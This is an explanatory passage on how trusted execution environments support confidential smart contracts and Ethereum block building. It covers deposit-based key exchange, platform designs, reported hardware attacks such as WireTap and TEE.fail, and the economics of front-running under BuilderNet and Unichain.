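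Suppose A and B each have a data set that the other needs, and each has already sent the other an encrypted copy. Cooperating means handing over the decryption key. A confidential contract could manage the exchange:

1. Before block 1,000, each owner locks a deposit of 3 and registers a hash of its key. If only one of them does so, the contract returns that deposit.
2. Before block 1,100, each agent sends its key to the contract, encrypted so that only the contract can read it.
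3. At block 1,100, the contract compares the keys with the registered hashes and passes each valid key to the other side.
4. An agent that sent a valid key gets its deposit back. An agent that did not forfeits its deposit to the other side.

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the result is:

| | B sends its key | B sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A sends its key | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| A sends nothing | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

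If B sends nothing while A cooperates, B gets 5 but loses its deposit of 3, and A receives that deposit. Each agent now does better by sending its key, whatever the other does. Any deposit above 2 has this effect. Switching off an enclave doesn't help its owner, because the contract treats a missing key as defection. The contract has to be confidential because anyone could read a key posted to an ordinary public blockchain.

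Neither agent needs to read the other's code. The deposits change the payoffs, so this is not a program equilibrium. The arrangement would work just as well for human traders. Reading the code is still useful for promises that the contract cannot check, such as a promise not to resell the data. The contract also cannot check the data's quality.

A contract needs outside evidence to verify moves made outside the blockchain. In Tennenholtz's disk-space example, it would need evidence of whether B's disk was open. Suppose this evidence correctly identifies a defector with probability s and wrongly identifies an honest player as one with probability e. The deposit then has to exceed 2/(s − e). If e is 5%, this threshold is about 2.7 when s is 80% and 8 when s is 30%.

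Paying forfeited deposits to the other side also gives each owner a reason to fake evidence. If A cooperates and then convinces the contract that an honest B defected, A gets 6 and B gets 0. *zk-agreements* (Liu and Green, 2025) has an independent evaluator collect the evidence. An enclave checks it against the agreement's private terms and calculates what fraction of them the seller met. A public contract divides the money in that proportion, so if 1,000 is in escrow and the fraction is 0.8, the seller gets 800 and the buyer recovers 200. Both sides still have to trust the evaluator's measurements.

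### The running platforms

| Platform | Keys | Who can run a node | What a contract can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis Sapphire | A committee manages the keys, and transaction keys change regularly | Validators with at least 5 million staked ROSE, the platform's token; committee members also need the network's approval | Money on its own ledger, and secret inputs and results |
| Secret Network | The nodes' enclaves share a master key | Since the 2025 attacks, machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and others by allowlist or vote | Private tokens on its own ledger, and secret inputs and results |
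| Phala | Enclaves pass keys to a new software version only if the chain has approved it | Its current cloud service uses hosting companies' Intel TDX machines | Accounts on other blockchains, and secrets inside the enclave |

Oasis Sapphire closely follows the Ekiden design. It may run a transaction before the blockchain commits it, but it withholds the key to the result until the transaction is committed. It also runs contracts written for Ethereum, so developers could adapt existing escrow code.

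Phala designed its contracts mainly to serve other blockchains. Its documentation advised developers to keep a token's balances on Ethereum and use a Phala contract to operate the token. A contract that moves money on another chain generally needs a signing key for that chain, so anyone who steals the key from the enclave can take the money.

The Internet Computer, another blockchain, has opened one group of machines with AMD SEV-SNP enclaves. MPost's *ICP Introduces TEE Subnet To Enable Secure, Enterprise‑Grade On‑Chain Computation* describes the group as a test environment with seven nodes and restricted access.

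On all these platforms, a contract can make two agents' payments conditional on each other, but it cannot enforce promises elsewhere.

### Privacy flaws with the hardware intact

Jean-Louis and colleagues reviewed the code of the Secret, Oasis, Phala and Obscuro platforms. They found ways for operators to learn private information without breaking an enclave.

One leak came from storage access. A private token transfer on Secret reads the sender's balance and then the receiver's. The balances are encrypted, but the operator's machine fetches the records and can see which ones the enclave requests, so an operator could trace who paid whom by adding a print statement to the software. Oasis also revealed which individual records were accessed, while Phala and Obscuro revealed only which 4-kilobyte block the enclave was using.

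Secret also lacked Ekiden's protection against rewinding. Its enclaves did not check that a transaction was on the blockchain before running it, so an operator could save the contract's state, run a transaction, note the effects and restore the state. The researchers could use this to find account balances and past transfer amounts. They also showed how an operator could profit by trading just ahead of other users. In the data exchange above, B might run A's message early on its own node, obtain A's key, and only then decide whether to send its own.

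The third problem was Secret's update process. Any program signed by Secret's developers could open the stored master key. The developers could therefore have written a program that printed the key, run it privately and decrypted every transaction. Nobody accused them of this, but they couldn't prove they hadn't done it. Oasis and Phala avoided the problem by having enclaves check that the blockchain had approved an update.

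Secret's developers added defences against rewinding after the researchers contacted them. When the paper appeared, token transfers still revealed their receivers.

### Hardware breaks

Attackers have broken TEEs by reading or altering the traces that protected data leaves in the processor and memory. In 2022, researchers reported that ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in Intel processors, had exposed Secret Network's master key, which can decrypt every transaction on the network. Jean-Louis and colleagues cite the case as a reason to split keys among machines and change them regularly.

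The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists later attacks, including Downfall on SGX and CacheWarp on SEV-SNP in 2023, and TDXdown on TDX in 2024. Hardware makers can often fix the flaws behind such attacks with updates. The attacks of autumn 2025 are harder to fix because they use a device attached to the server's memory.

| | WireTap (September 2025) | TEE.fail (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware affected | SGX servers with DDR4 memory | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP servers with the newer DDR5 memory |
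| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time to extract an Intel signing key | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Networks and services affected in demonstrations | Secret, Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE | Phala's dstack software, the block-building network BuilderNet, and Automata's service for checking quotes on blockchains |

Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail researchers extracted signing keys even from some fully updated machines.

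According to Secret Network, the WireTap researchers used a forged quote to create a false enclave on its test network and read confidential data. The researchers told the company they had taken nothing from the main network. The TEE.fail team forged a TDX quote with meaningless measurements that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. CyberInsider reports that the team also bypassed both TDX and Nvidia's GPU protection on dstack, and read users' data from notebooks and language-model interfaces.

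Intel and AMD both say they do not claim that their products resist this kind of physical attack. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation.

The networks responded by restricting who could take part:

- Secret stopped accepting new nodes, made an allowlist of existing ones and replaced its master key. It later let machines on Azure join without individual approval, because Microsoft vouches that they are in its data centres.
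- Phala announced that it would abandon SGX for TDX and Nvidia's confidential GPUs, according to the security firm Hacken. TEE.fail then broke TDX too.
- Oasis says that the attacks did not affect it. Its critical parts use first-generation SGX, which encrypts memory differently, and a forged quote alone does not let a machine join its key committee. This is the company's own account, and the WireTap demonstrations were on other networks.

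*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written in 2026 by an engineer at Ritual, a company building its own TEE-based blockchain, surveyed the aftermath. Every network that published a response either already controlled who could join or began to do so. The main loss was therefore openness, since a valid attestation quote was no longer enough to join.

The original proposal has the same problem if owners keep enclaves on their own premises, since an attestation quote does not show where a machine is. According to the survey, a TDX quote from Google's cloud looks the same as one from a machine in someone's basement. Azure and Amazon's Nitro sign statements that identify their own machines. Intel has designed a similar statement that any hosting company could sign, but has not released the tools for it. Secret, Oasis and others have started Proof of Cloud,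 a project in which people confirm in person that a provider controls a particular machine. Inspecting every processor this way takes too much work for a large network.

### What an attacker gains from each kind of break

A break can reveal secrets, let an attacker forge a program's identity, or make a genuine program produce wrong results. In the data exchange with deposits, suppose B is the attacker, A is honest, and the blockchain accepts an attested result from a single enclave, as Ekiden can:

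| What fails | Example | What B can do | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | ÆPIC Leak | Read A's key early and withhold its own | 3, 2 |
| Code identity | WireTap and TEE.fail | Run a false contract program that takes A's key and reports that A sent nothing | −3, 8 |
| Correct results | CacheWarp | Make the genuine program reach the same false conclusion | −3, 8 |

The deposit makes the loss of secrecy unprofitable for B, although outsiders might also obtain the data. The deposit also makes the other two failures worse for A, because B can take both A's key and A's deposit.

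Program equilibrium depends directly on code identity and correct results, but not on secrecy, since the theory assumes that the players can read each other's programs. In practice, the keys that sign attestation quotes and control money must stay secret. The WireTap attack forged quotes after reading memory, so an agent can't assume a leak is harmless just because its program is public.

Running a contract on many machines protects its results but puts its secrets at greater risk. Suppose each machine independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, and a majority must agree on the result. With seven machines, the chance that an attacker controls a majority is about 0.02%. But if every machine holds the contract's key, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 30%, or about 49% with 13 machines. Splitting the key, as Ekiden's committee does, reduces the risk of a leak.

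Secret's validators all run each contract, which helps explain why the company says the 2025 attacks threatened privacy but not funds. An agent in its owner's enclave lacks this protection because nobody else runs the agent to check its moves.

### How people use the platforms

When Jean-Louis and colleagues studied Secret, its most popular contract was a private token with about 36,000 accounts and 500,000 interactions. Users relied on the contract's code and did not need to know what software other users were running. Contracts in which two owners' agents check each other's code before moving are hard to find on any of these platforms. The platforms' years of operation have tested key management, updates and emergency responses with real money at stake, but they provide almost no evidence on whether rival owners would agree on programs or keep to an allowlist.

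Newer products use attestation for AI, but mainly to let customers check a supplier. Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026) describes virtual machines that provide an Intel-signed attestation on request, which lets users of a hosted model check the machine that receives their prompts. In August, Secret Network Foundation's *AITECH Cloud Network and Secret Network Partner to Bring Confidential AI* (2026) announced a plan to add confidential computing to Agent Forge, an AI agent product.

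In July 2026, SCRT Labs, the main developer of Secret's original contract platform, proposed moving the network's token to Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. Its *Signaling Proposal* said the company would stop supporting the old blockchain on September 1 whatever the token holders decided. A rival *Signaling Proposal* and *Secret^3*, both by other members of the community, proposed keeping the blockchain running.

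The announcement, *$SCRT is Moving to Arbitrum*, warned that tokens left in contracts at the time of the move might be lost permanently. Two agents with deposits locked in a contract past that date could therefore have lost their deposits, even if both agents had cooperated and nobody had broken an enclave.

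## Enclaves in Ethereum block building

Traders on Ethereum compete with each other, and sometimes with the companies that build its blocks, but they have to show those companies their strategies before a trade can happen. BuilderNet, a network launched in late 2024, let traders check the builder's code by remote attestation before revealing their strategies. It handled real money and brought together companies that had been rivals. By November 2026, however, it had moved its block-building machines out of enclaves, at least temporarily.

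### How a trade gets into a block

Ethereum adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds. Many pending transactions wait in the mempool, a queue that anyone can read. Their order within a block matters because each trade on a blockchain exchange changes the price for the next one.

Automated traders called searchers profit from this order. BTC-Echo's *Ethereum* describes the sandwich, in which a bot spots a large purchase in the mempool, buys just before it and sells just after it at the higher price. In arbitrage, a searcher buys a token where it is cheap and sells it where it is expensive. A backrun is a trade placed directly after someone else's, often to profit from the price gap the first trade opened.

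1. A searcher sends a block builder a bundle, which is a set of transactions in a fixed order with a payment for including them.
2. The builder combines bundles with other order flow, the stream of pending transactions from users and traders, to make a candidate block.
3. Builders bid for the right to have their block used. The bids go to the proposer, whose turn it is to add a block.
4. An intermediary called a relay passes on the bids. It withholds each block's contents until the proposer has signed a commitment to publish that block unchanged.
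5. The winning builder keeps whatever the traders paid beyond its own bid.

The relay hides the block from the proposer, but nothing in this process hides the bundles from the builder. A builder can front-run a searcher by copying a profitable bundle, putting its own version first and leaving the original out. nuConstruct's *Builders' Defection and Incentive Compatibility* notes that the searcher can hardly detect this, because being copied looks the same as losing the auction.

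Traders may have little legal protection either. In April 2023, two brothers who controlled a proposer used a faulty signature to make a relay release a block's contents early. They then published a different block, in which sandwich bots bought tokens from them at inflated prices and lost about $25 million. A US judge acquitted the brothers on November 16, 2026. According to BTC-Echo, she reasoned that fraud requires a deception that the victim relied on, and that the relay had simply failed to check the signature properly.

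### Two traders and one opportunity

Suppose a price gap between two exchanges will last for one block. Closing it is worth $8,000 to trader A and $6,000 to trader B. Neither knows the other's value, only that it is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000. Both send a builder a bundle with a sealed bid, and the higher bidder pays its bid.

If the builder runs attested code that keeps bundles secret from its operator, each trader does best to bid half its value. If B follows this rule, A's bid of b wins with probability b/5,000, so A's expected profit is (8,000 − b) × b/5,000, which is highest at b = 4,000. A bids $4,000, beats B's bid of $3,000 and makes a profit of $4,000.

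Now suppose the builder's operator can see the traders' transactions. nuConstruct estimates that a builder could capture about 74% of the value of an arbitrage of this type by copying it, which here is $5,920. That is more than A's $4,000 bid, so the operator copies the trade and A gets nothing. A has to bid $5,920 to make copying unprofitable. If both traders bid 74% of their values, neither gains by changing its bid. A higher bid costs more than the extra chance of winning is worth, and the operator copies any winning trade with a lower bid.

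| | Operator cannot look | Operator looks, and traders bid as before | Operator can look, and traders bid enough to deter copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's bid | $4,000 | $4,000 | $5,920 |
| B's bid | $3,000 | $3,000 | $4,440 |
| A's profit | $4,000 | $0 | $2,080 |
| Builder's income before paying the proposer | $4,000 | $5,920 | $5,920 |

Attestation is worth $1,920 to A on this trade, and the builder loses the same amount. A builder that can see the trades it receives could use the extra income to outbid an attested builder for the block. The attested builder therefore has to attract trades that the other builder doesn't get.

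A also has a reason to send the bundle to both builders, even if it values attestation highly and cannot check the other builder's code. Suppose the attested builder produces 30% of blocks and the other produces 50%. Sending the bundle only to the attested builder earns A an average of 0.3 × $4,000 = $1,200. Also sending it to the other builder, with the higher bid, adds an average of 0.5 × $2,080 = $1,040.

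### Refunds

The code inside an enclave can also fix how traders' payments are split. In an order-flow auction, searchers bid for the right to backrun a user's transaction, and part of the winning bid goes to the user. BuilderNet (2025) added a setting that lets each bundle specify a refund between 1% and 99% of its payment. If a searcher pays $80 and the refund is set to 90%, the user gets $72 and the builder has $8 left to bid for the block.

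BuilderNet also refunds traders according to what their orders add to a block. According to a reply on Flashbots' forum to 82y31's *Questions about BuilderNet Block‑Building, Refund Rule, and TEE Guarantees*, the network calculates the best block it could have built without each transaction. In the reply's example, A bids $4,000, but removing A's bundle would let in B's bundle at $3,000, so A contributes only $1,000. If the network refunded all of that, A would pay a net $3,000. The network can only refund money it hasn't paid to the proposer, so refunds also depend on how high other builders bid.

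### Flashbots' first enclave builder and SUAVE

Flashbots, a research and development company, has been designing enclave auctions for this market for years. Its *MEV-SGX* proposed a sealed-bid auction at a time when searchers had to go through a relay that Flashbots operated.

Flashbots announced its first working block builder inside Intel SGX on March 3, 2023, according to CoinDesk's *Flashbots Makes Privacy-Enhanced Block Builder Open Source on Ethereum Testnet Sepolia* (2023). The builder ran on Sepolia, a test network, and Flashbots planned to move it to the main network. The test showed that a block builder could run inside an enclave, but not whether rivals would trust one, because it involved no real money and only one operator.

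Flashbots introduced SUAVE in 2022 as a broader plan to spread block building across many parties. Flashbots tested parts of it, including private auctions for order flow and running searchers' code in enclaves. Flashbots' *decentralized building* turned SUAVE into a roadmap with several phases. *The MEV Letter*, a weekly newsletter, lists BuilderNet among several projects on that roadmap, which leads towards a market that anyone can join.

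### BuilderNet

Flashbots, Beaverbuild and Nethermind launched BuilderNet on November 26, 2024. Beaverbuild was then one of the two companies that together built about 90% of Ethereum's blocks. Flashbots stopped running its own centralised builders on December 5, apart from a few backups, and Beaverbuild later retired its builder to work on BuilderNet full time.

The original design worked as follows:

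1. BuilderNet published the builder's source code and a list of allowed measurements. Anyone could rebuild the virtual machine and compare the result.
2. An approved operator started the machine in Intel TDX. BuilderHub, a central service, checked its attestation and internet address before sending it configuration and secrets.
3. The new node registered a certificate and a public key with BuilderHub, which also gave nodes a list of the others.
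4. A trader checked a node's quote against the allowed measurements and sent it encrypted bundles.
5. The nodes shared all their order flow and ran the same algorithm. They knew one another's bids and did not try to outbid each other.
6. When a node won a block, the network calculated the refunds.

The fifth step resembles cooperation between CliqueBots. Flashbots and Beaverbuild had competed for order flow and blocks, but now each company's machine shared its order flow with any approved copy of the same program. This cooperation might hurt proposers, who earn more when builders outbid each other. The BuilderNet team expected little effect on proposers at launch, because builders were already withholding close to 1,000 ETH (Ethereum's currency) a week from them.

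Operators could still make some choices without changing the measurement. They could exclude transactions from certain addresses to comply with their own legal policies. Version 1.2 also let them restart services, load new configuration from BuilderHub and switch on SSH, a tool for remote access that was off by default. A matching measurement did not show whether SSH was on, so a trader had to study the code to learn whether an operator could use it to read orders.

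Some ordering privileges also require permission. BuilderNet's *How to participate* explains that professional market makers can send price updates that go at the top of a block. This helps them avoid trading at outdated prices, but they need an access key, which the BuilderNet team issues on request.

Rated's *PBS Landscape* dashboard shows BuilderNet with 29.9% of blocks in an undated snapshot of about 7,000 blocks, roughly one day's worth. Titan, which nuConstruct classes as a builder that doesn't use TEEs, had 50.6%, and Quasar had 15.5%. BuilderNet (2025) introduced faster ways to submit blocks in a December release, but 2026 figures for the network's delay and total refunds are hard to find.

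#### Out of the enclaves

An undated documentation page, BuilderNet's *Verifiable system integrity*, states that all the network's builder instances run in TDX. In August 2026, Flashbots promised in its *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* to patch the hosts of BuilderNet nodes against newly disclosed TDX flaws, which suggests that the nodes were still running in TDX then. By November, BuilderNet had changed its home page to say that its nodes "are not running in TEEs" during a transition to a new security model, but that its backrunning and routing services still are.

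For now, traders who send bundles to a BuilderNet node have to trust its operator, much as they would have to trust Titan. The page calls the arrangement temporary but gives no reason for it.

### Traders' bots beside the order stream

A builder has the opposite problem when it wants a trader's help. Price gaps that an arbitrage bot could close often remain at the end of a block. Bakhtin, Erdmann and colleagues estimate in *Searching in TDX* that builders missed $2.6 million of such opportunities in May 2024. The bot has to see the unfinished block to find them, but it could then front-run everyone whose transactions are in the block. The trader won't give the builder a copy of the bot.

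Flashbots put the bot in a TDX virtual machine that receives data from the builder:

1. Flashbots publishes a minimal machine image that gives only the trader's key access. The trader inspects it and checks its measurement.
2. The trader loads its bot. Flashbots then cuts the trader's connection and starts the data stream.
3. The builder sends the prices and balances that would result from its block, without showing who traded or what they bid.
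4. A firewall outside the machine lets the bot send trades only to that builder.
5. The trader receives the bot's logs after two minutes, or about ten blocks, when most of the information is no longer useful for front-running.

nuConstruct moved its arbitrage bot into such a machine without changing its code. It placed 440 bundles in blocks, at about the same success rate as before. A machine cost between $800 and $5,000 a month, mainly because of the large disks and memory the bots need.

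In this first version, only the trader could rely on attestation. The builder had to trust Flashbots to configure the firewall and delay the logs, since both controls were outside the measured image. Bakhtin and colleagues planned to move them inside so that builders could check them too. Even then, the builder could check only the restrictions around the bot, not its strategy, as with a public wrapper around a private agent.

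Flashbots later also used enclaves for its order-flow auctions. Previously, users chose which details of a transaction searchers could see. In Flashbots' *Enabling TEE searching for Protect fast mode*, searchers inside TEEs receive the full transaction, so they can calculate a better backrun and pay the user a larger refund. The user has to rely on the sandbox to stop the searcher from front-running them.

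### Unichain

Unichain is a network that Uniswap Labs built on top of Ethereum. Blockworks reported plans to build Unichain's blocks inside Intel TDX, and the builder was live on the main network by May 2025. The enclave decrypts pending transactions, orders them by fee and leaves out any that would fail. It releases partial blocks every 200 to 250 milliseconds.

Anyone can check whether a finished block orders its transactions by fee. But an operator who could read pending transactions could front-run a trader by offering a slightly higher fee, and the block would still be in fee order. The ordering rule protects traders only if the enclave also keeps their transactions secret.

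Attested builders produce all of Unichain's blocks, so its traders don't choose between an attested builder and a rival that can see their transactions. Unichain therefore shows that attested building can work at high speed, but not that traders prefer it.

| System | What the quote covers | Who runs the machines | Who can check whose code | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX builder, 2023 | The block-building program | Flashbots | Traders can check the builder | Test network only |
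| BuilderNet in TDX, from 2024 | The virtual machine's image | Approved operators in approved clouds | Traders can check nodes, and nodes rely on BuilderHub's checks of one another | About 30% of blocks in Rated's undated snapshot |
| Traders' bots in TDX, first version | The image into which the trader loads its bot | Flashbots | The trader can check the machine, but the builder cannot check the bot or firewall | 440 bundles |
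| Unichain, from 2025 | The block builder | The network's own operator | Users can check the builder | All blocks on that network |

### Is reputation enough?

A builder that copies bundles risks losing its customers. nuConstruct asks whether this risk is enough to keep builders honest. Let Δ be the amount a builder could gain by copying for one month and π its honest monthly income. Traders detect the copying with probability p and then leave for good. If a dollar next month is worth δ dollars today, honesty pays when

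Δ ≤ p × π × δ/(1 − δ).

A builder therefore stays honest if it would gain little from copying, if detection is likely, or if it cares enough about future income. nuConstruct concludes that this condition fails for every major builder without a TEE. It estimates that these builders could have gained about $26 million by copying between September 2024 and August 2025, but it does not report that any of them did.

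The conclusion depends on a questionable comparison. For Titan, nuConstruct puts the possible gain at $9.01 million and honest income at $2.25 million a month. But $9.01 million is the gain from the whole year, and the calculation treats it as the gain from a single month with a single chance of detection. Spread evenly over twelve months, it is about $750,000 a month, which makes honesty much easier to sustain:

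| Chance that traders detect a month of copying | Minimum value today of a dollar next year, using the yearly gain | Minimum value, using the monthly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.74 | $0.04 |
| 1% | $0.97 | $0.70 |

Many businesses value next year's income at more than 70 cents on the dollar, so reputation could keep Titan honest even if traders detected copying only 1% of the time. Titan would be more tempted to copy in an unusually volatile month, and reputation would fail to deter it if detection were even rarer or if traders had no alternative to Titan.

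nuConstruct also compares what traders paid. Searchers on BuilderNet gave the builder 12.3% of their trades' value, the lowest share at any major builder. This is the pattern in the worked example, where traders bid less if the operator cannot look. The trades on BuilderNet also had the highest value to a potential copier, which nuConstruct takes as a sign that searchers sent it their most vulnerable strategies.

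The second finding partly follows from the first, because nuConstruct calculates a copier's gain by subtracting the trader's bid. A low bid therefore makes a trade look more tempting to copy, whatever the reason the bid is low. Traders might have bid less on BuilderNet because it received different kinds of trades or because there was less competition for them. nuConstruct also had a stake in the result, since it had worked with Flashbots to run its own bot in TDX.

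### Criticisms and replies

Enclaves have not ended the concentration of block building. No builder had more than 20% of the market in late 2022, but the top three, including BuilderNet, have about 96% in Rated's snapshot. ChainSafe's *Beyond MEV* asks whether BuilderNet's success would recreate the old centralisation. Hasu of Flashbots replies in the article that BuilderNet is meant to become a decentralised network with several teams and its own governance process. It already has several operators, so one can include a transaction that another refuses.

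The network still depends on a few suppliers. Microsoft's Azure cloud gave operators until September 12, 2025, to move to a new generation of TDX machines, after which the old ones would no longer restart. BuilderNet's *Engineering Sync Readout* (2025) reports that about one Azure machine had outdated TDX firmware for every five that were up to date. The team prepared an override so its software would accept the outdated machines. Rejecting them would have protected traders better, but Azure's delays could then have shut nodes out of the network.

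Operators with physical access are another concern, particularly since TEE.fail demonstrated a forged TDX quote in 2025. Flashbots replied that the attack affected only a laboratory copy of BuilderNet. On the live network, operators could use only approved clouds, and a forged quote would not get a machine past the list of approved IP addresses. This is a good defence of the network as it stood, but it relies on knowing who the operators are. Flashbots relied on this again in its August 2026 notice, which said the new TDX flaws did not affect BuilderNet because it had no "untrusted privileged users".

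Exclusive deals bypass the enclave. In 2024, builders competed to sign up wallets and trading bots that would send them order flow that no other builder would receive. According to BuilderNet's launch statement, almost all of the 1,000 ETH a week that builders withheld from proposers went to these partners. BuilderNet offers refunds under a public rule as an alternative, but a wallet may still prefer a larger private payment. The wallet's users may not know or care whether the builder runs attested code.

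Relays are also outside the enclave, and they see the finished block. BuilderNet has responded by choosing relays based on who runs them. Its *Updated MEV-Boost relay settings* limits relays run by teams that also build blocks to 10% of BuilderNet's bids each week.

A coming change to Ethereum would replace the relay with protocol rules. *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* (Chowdhary, 2026) gives October 26, 2026 as the date it reaches a test network. nuConstruct points out that the change protects proposers and builders from each other but does not stop a builder from reading searchers' bundles.

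### Who conditions on whose code?

The deal between a trader and a builder resembles the sale of an invention more than the Prisoner's Dilemma. The trader reveals a valuable trade, and the builder can either include it or exploit the idea without including it. Only the builder needs to make a commitment, so only the trader needs to check the other's program. The builder can test the trader's bundle and see what it pays without knowing the trader's program.

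Some designs share orders only if the recipient runs particular code. In Automata's *Block Builder Architecture*, an enclave holds users' pending transactions and releases them only to a builder that proves it is running the expected program in an enclave. BuilderNet went further in practice, because its nodes both gave and received orders on this condition. Different companies ran the nodes, and each could have profited by keeping its own orders or copying another's.

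BuilderNet's nodes were a weak test of program equilibrium. The companies agreed on one program before they joined, and Beaverbuild gave up its competing business to help develop it. Approved operators with known identities also had contracts and reputations to protect, and BuilderHub could refuse to admit any of them. The operators might therefore have kept cooperating without attestation.

BuilderNet's move out of enclaves is a chance to find out how much its participants relied on attestation. If searchers relied on it, they should now raise their bids to deter copying, or send their most vulnerable trades elsewhere. The companies that run the nodes should also become more reluctant to share orders with one another. If none of this happens, the participants were probably relying mostly on the operators' reputations.
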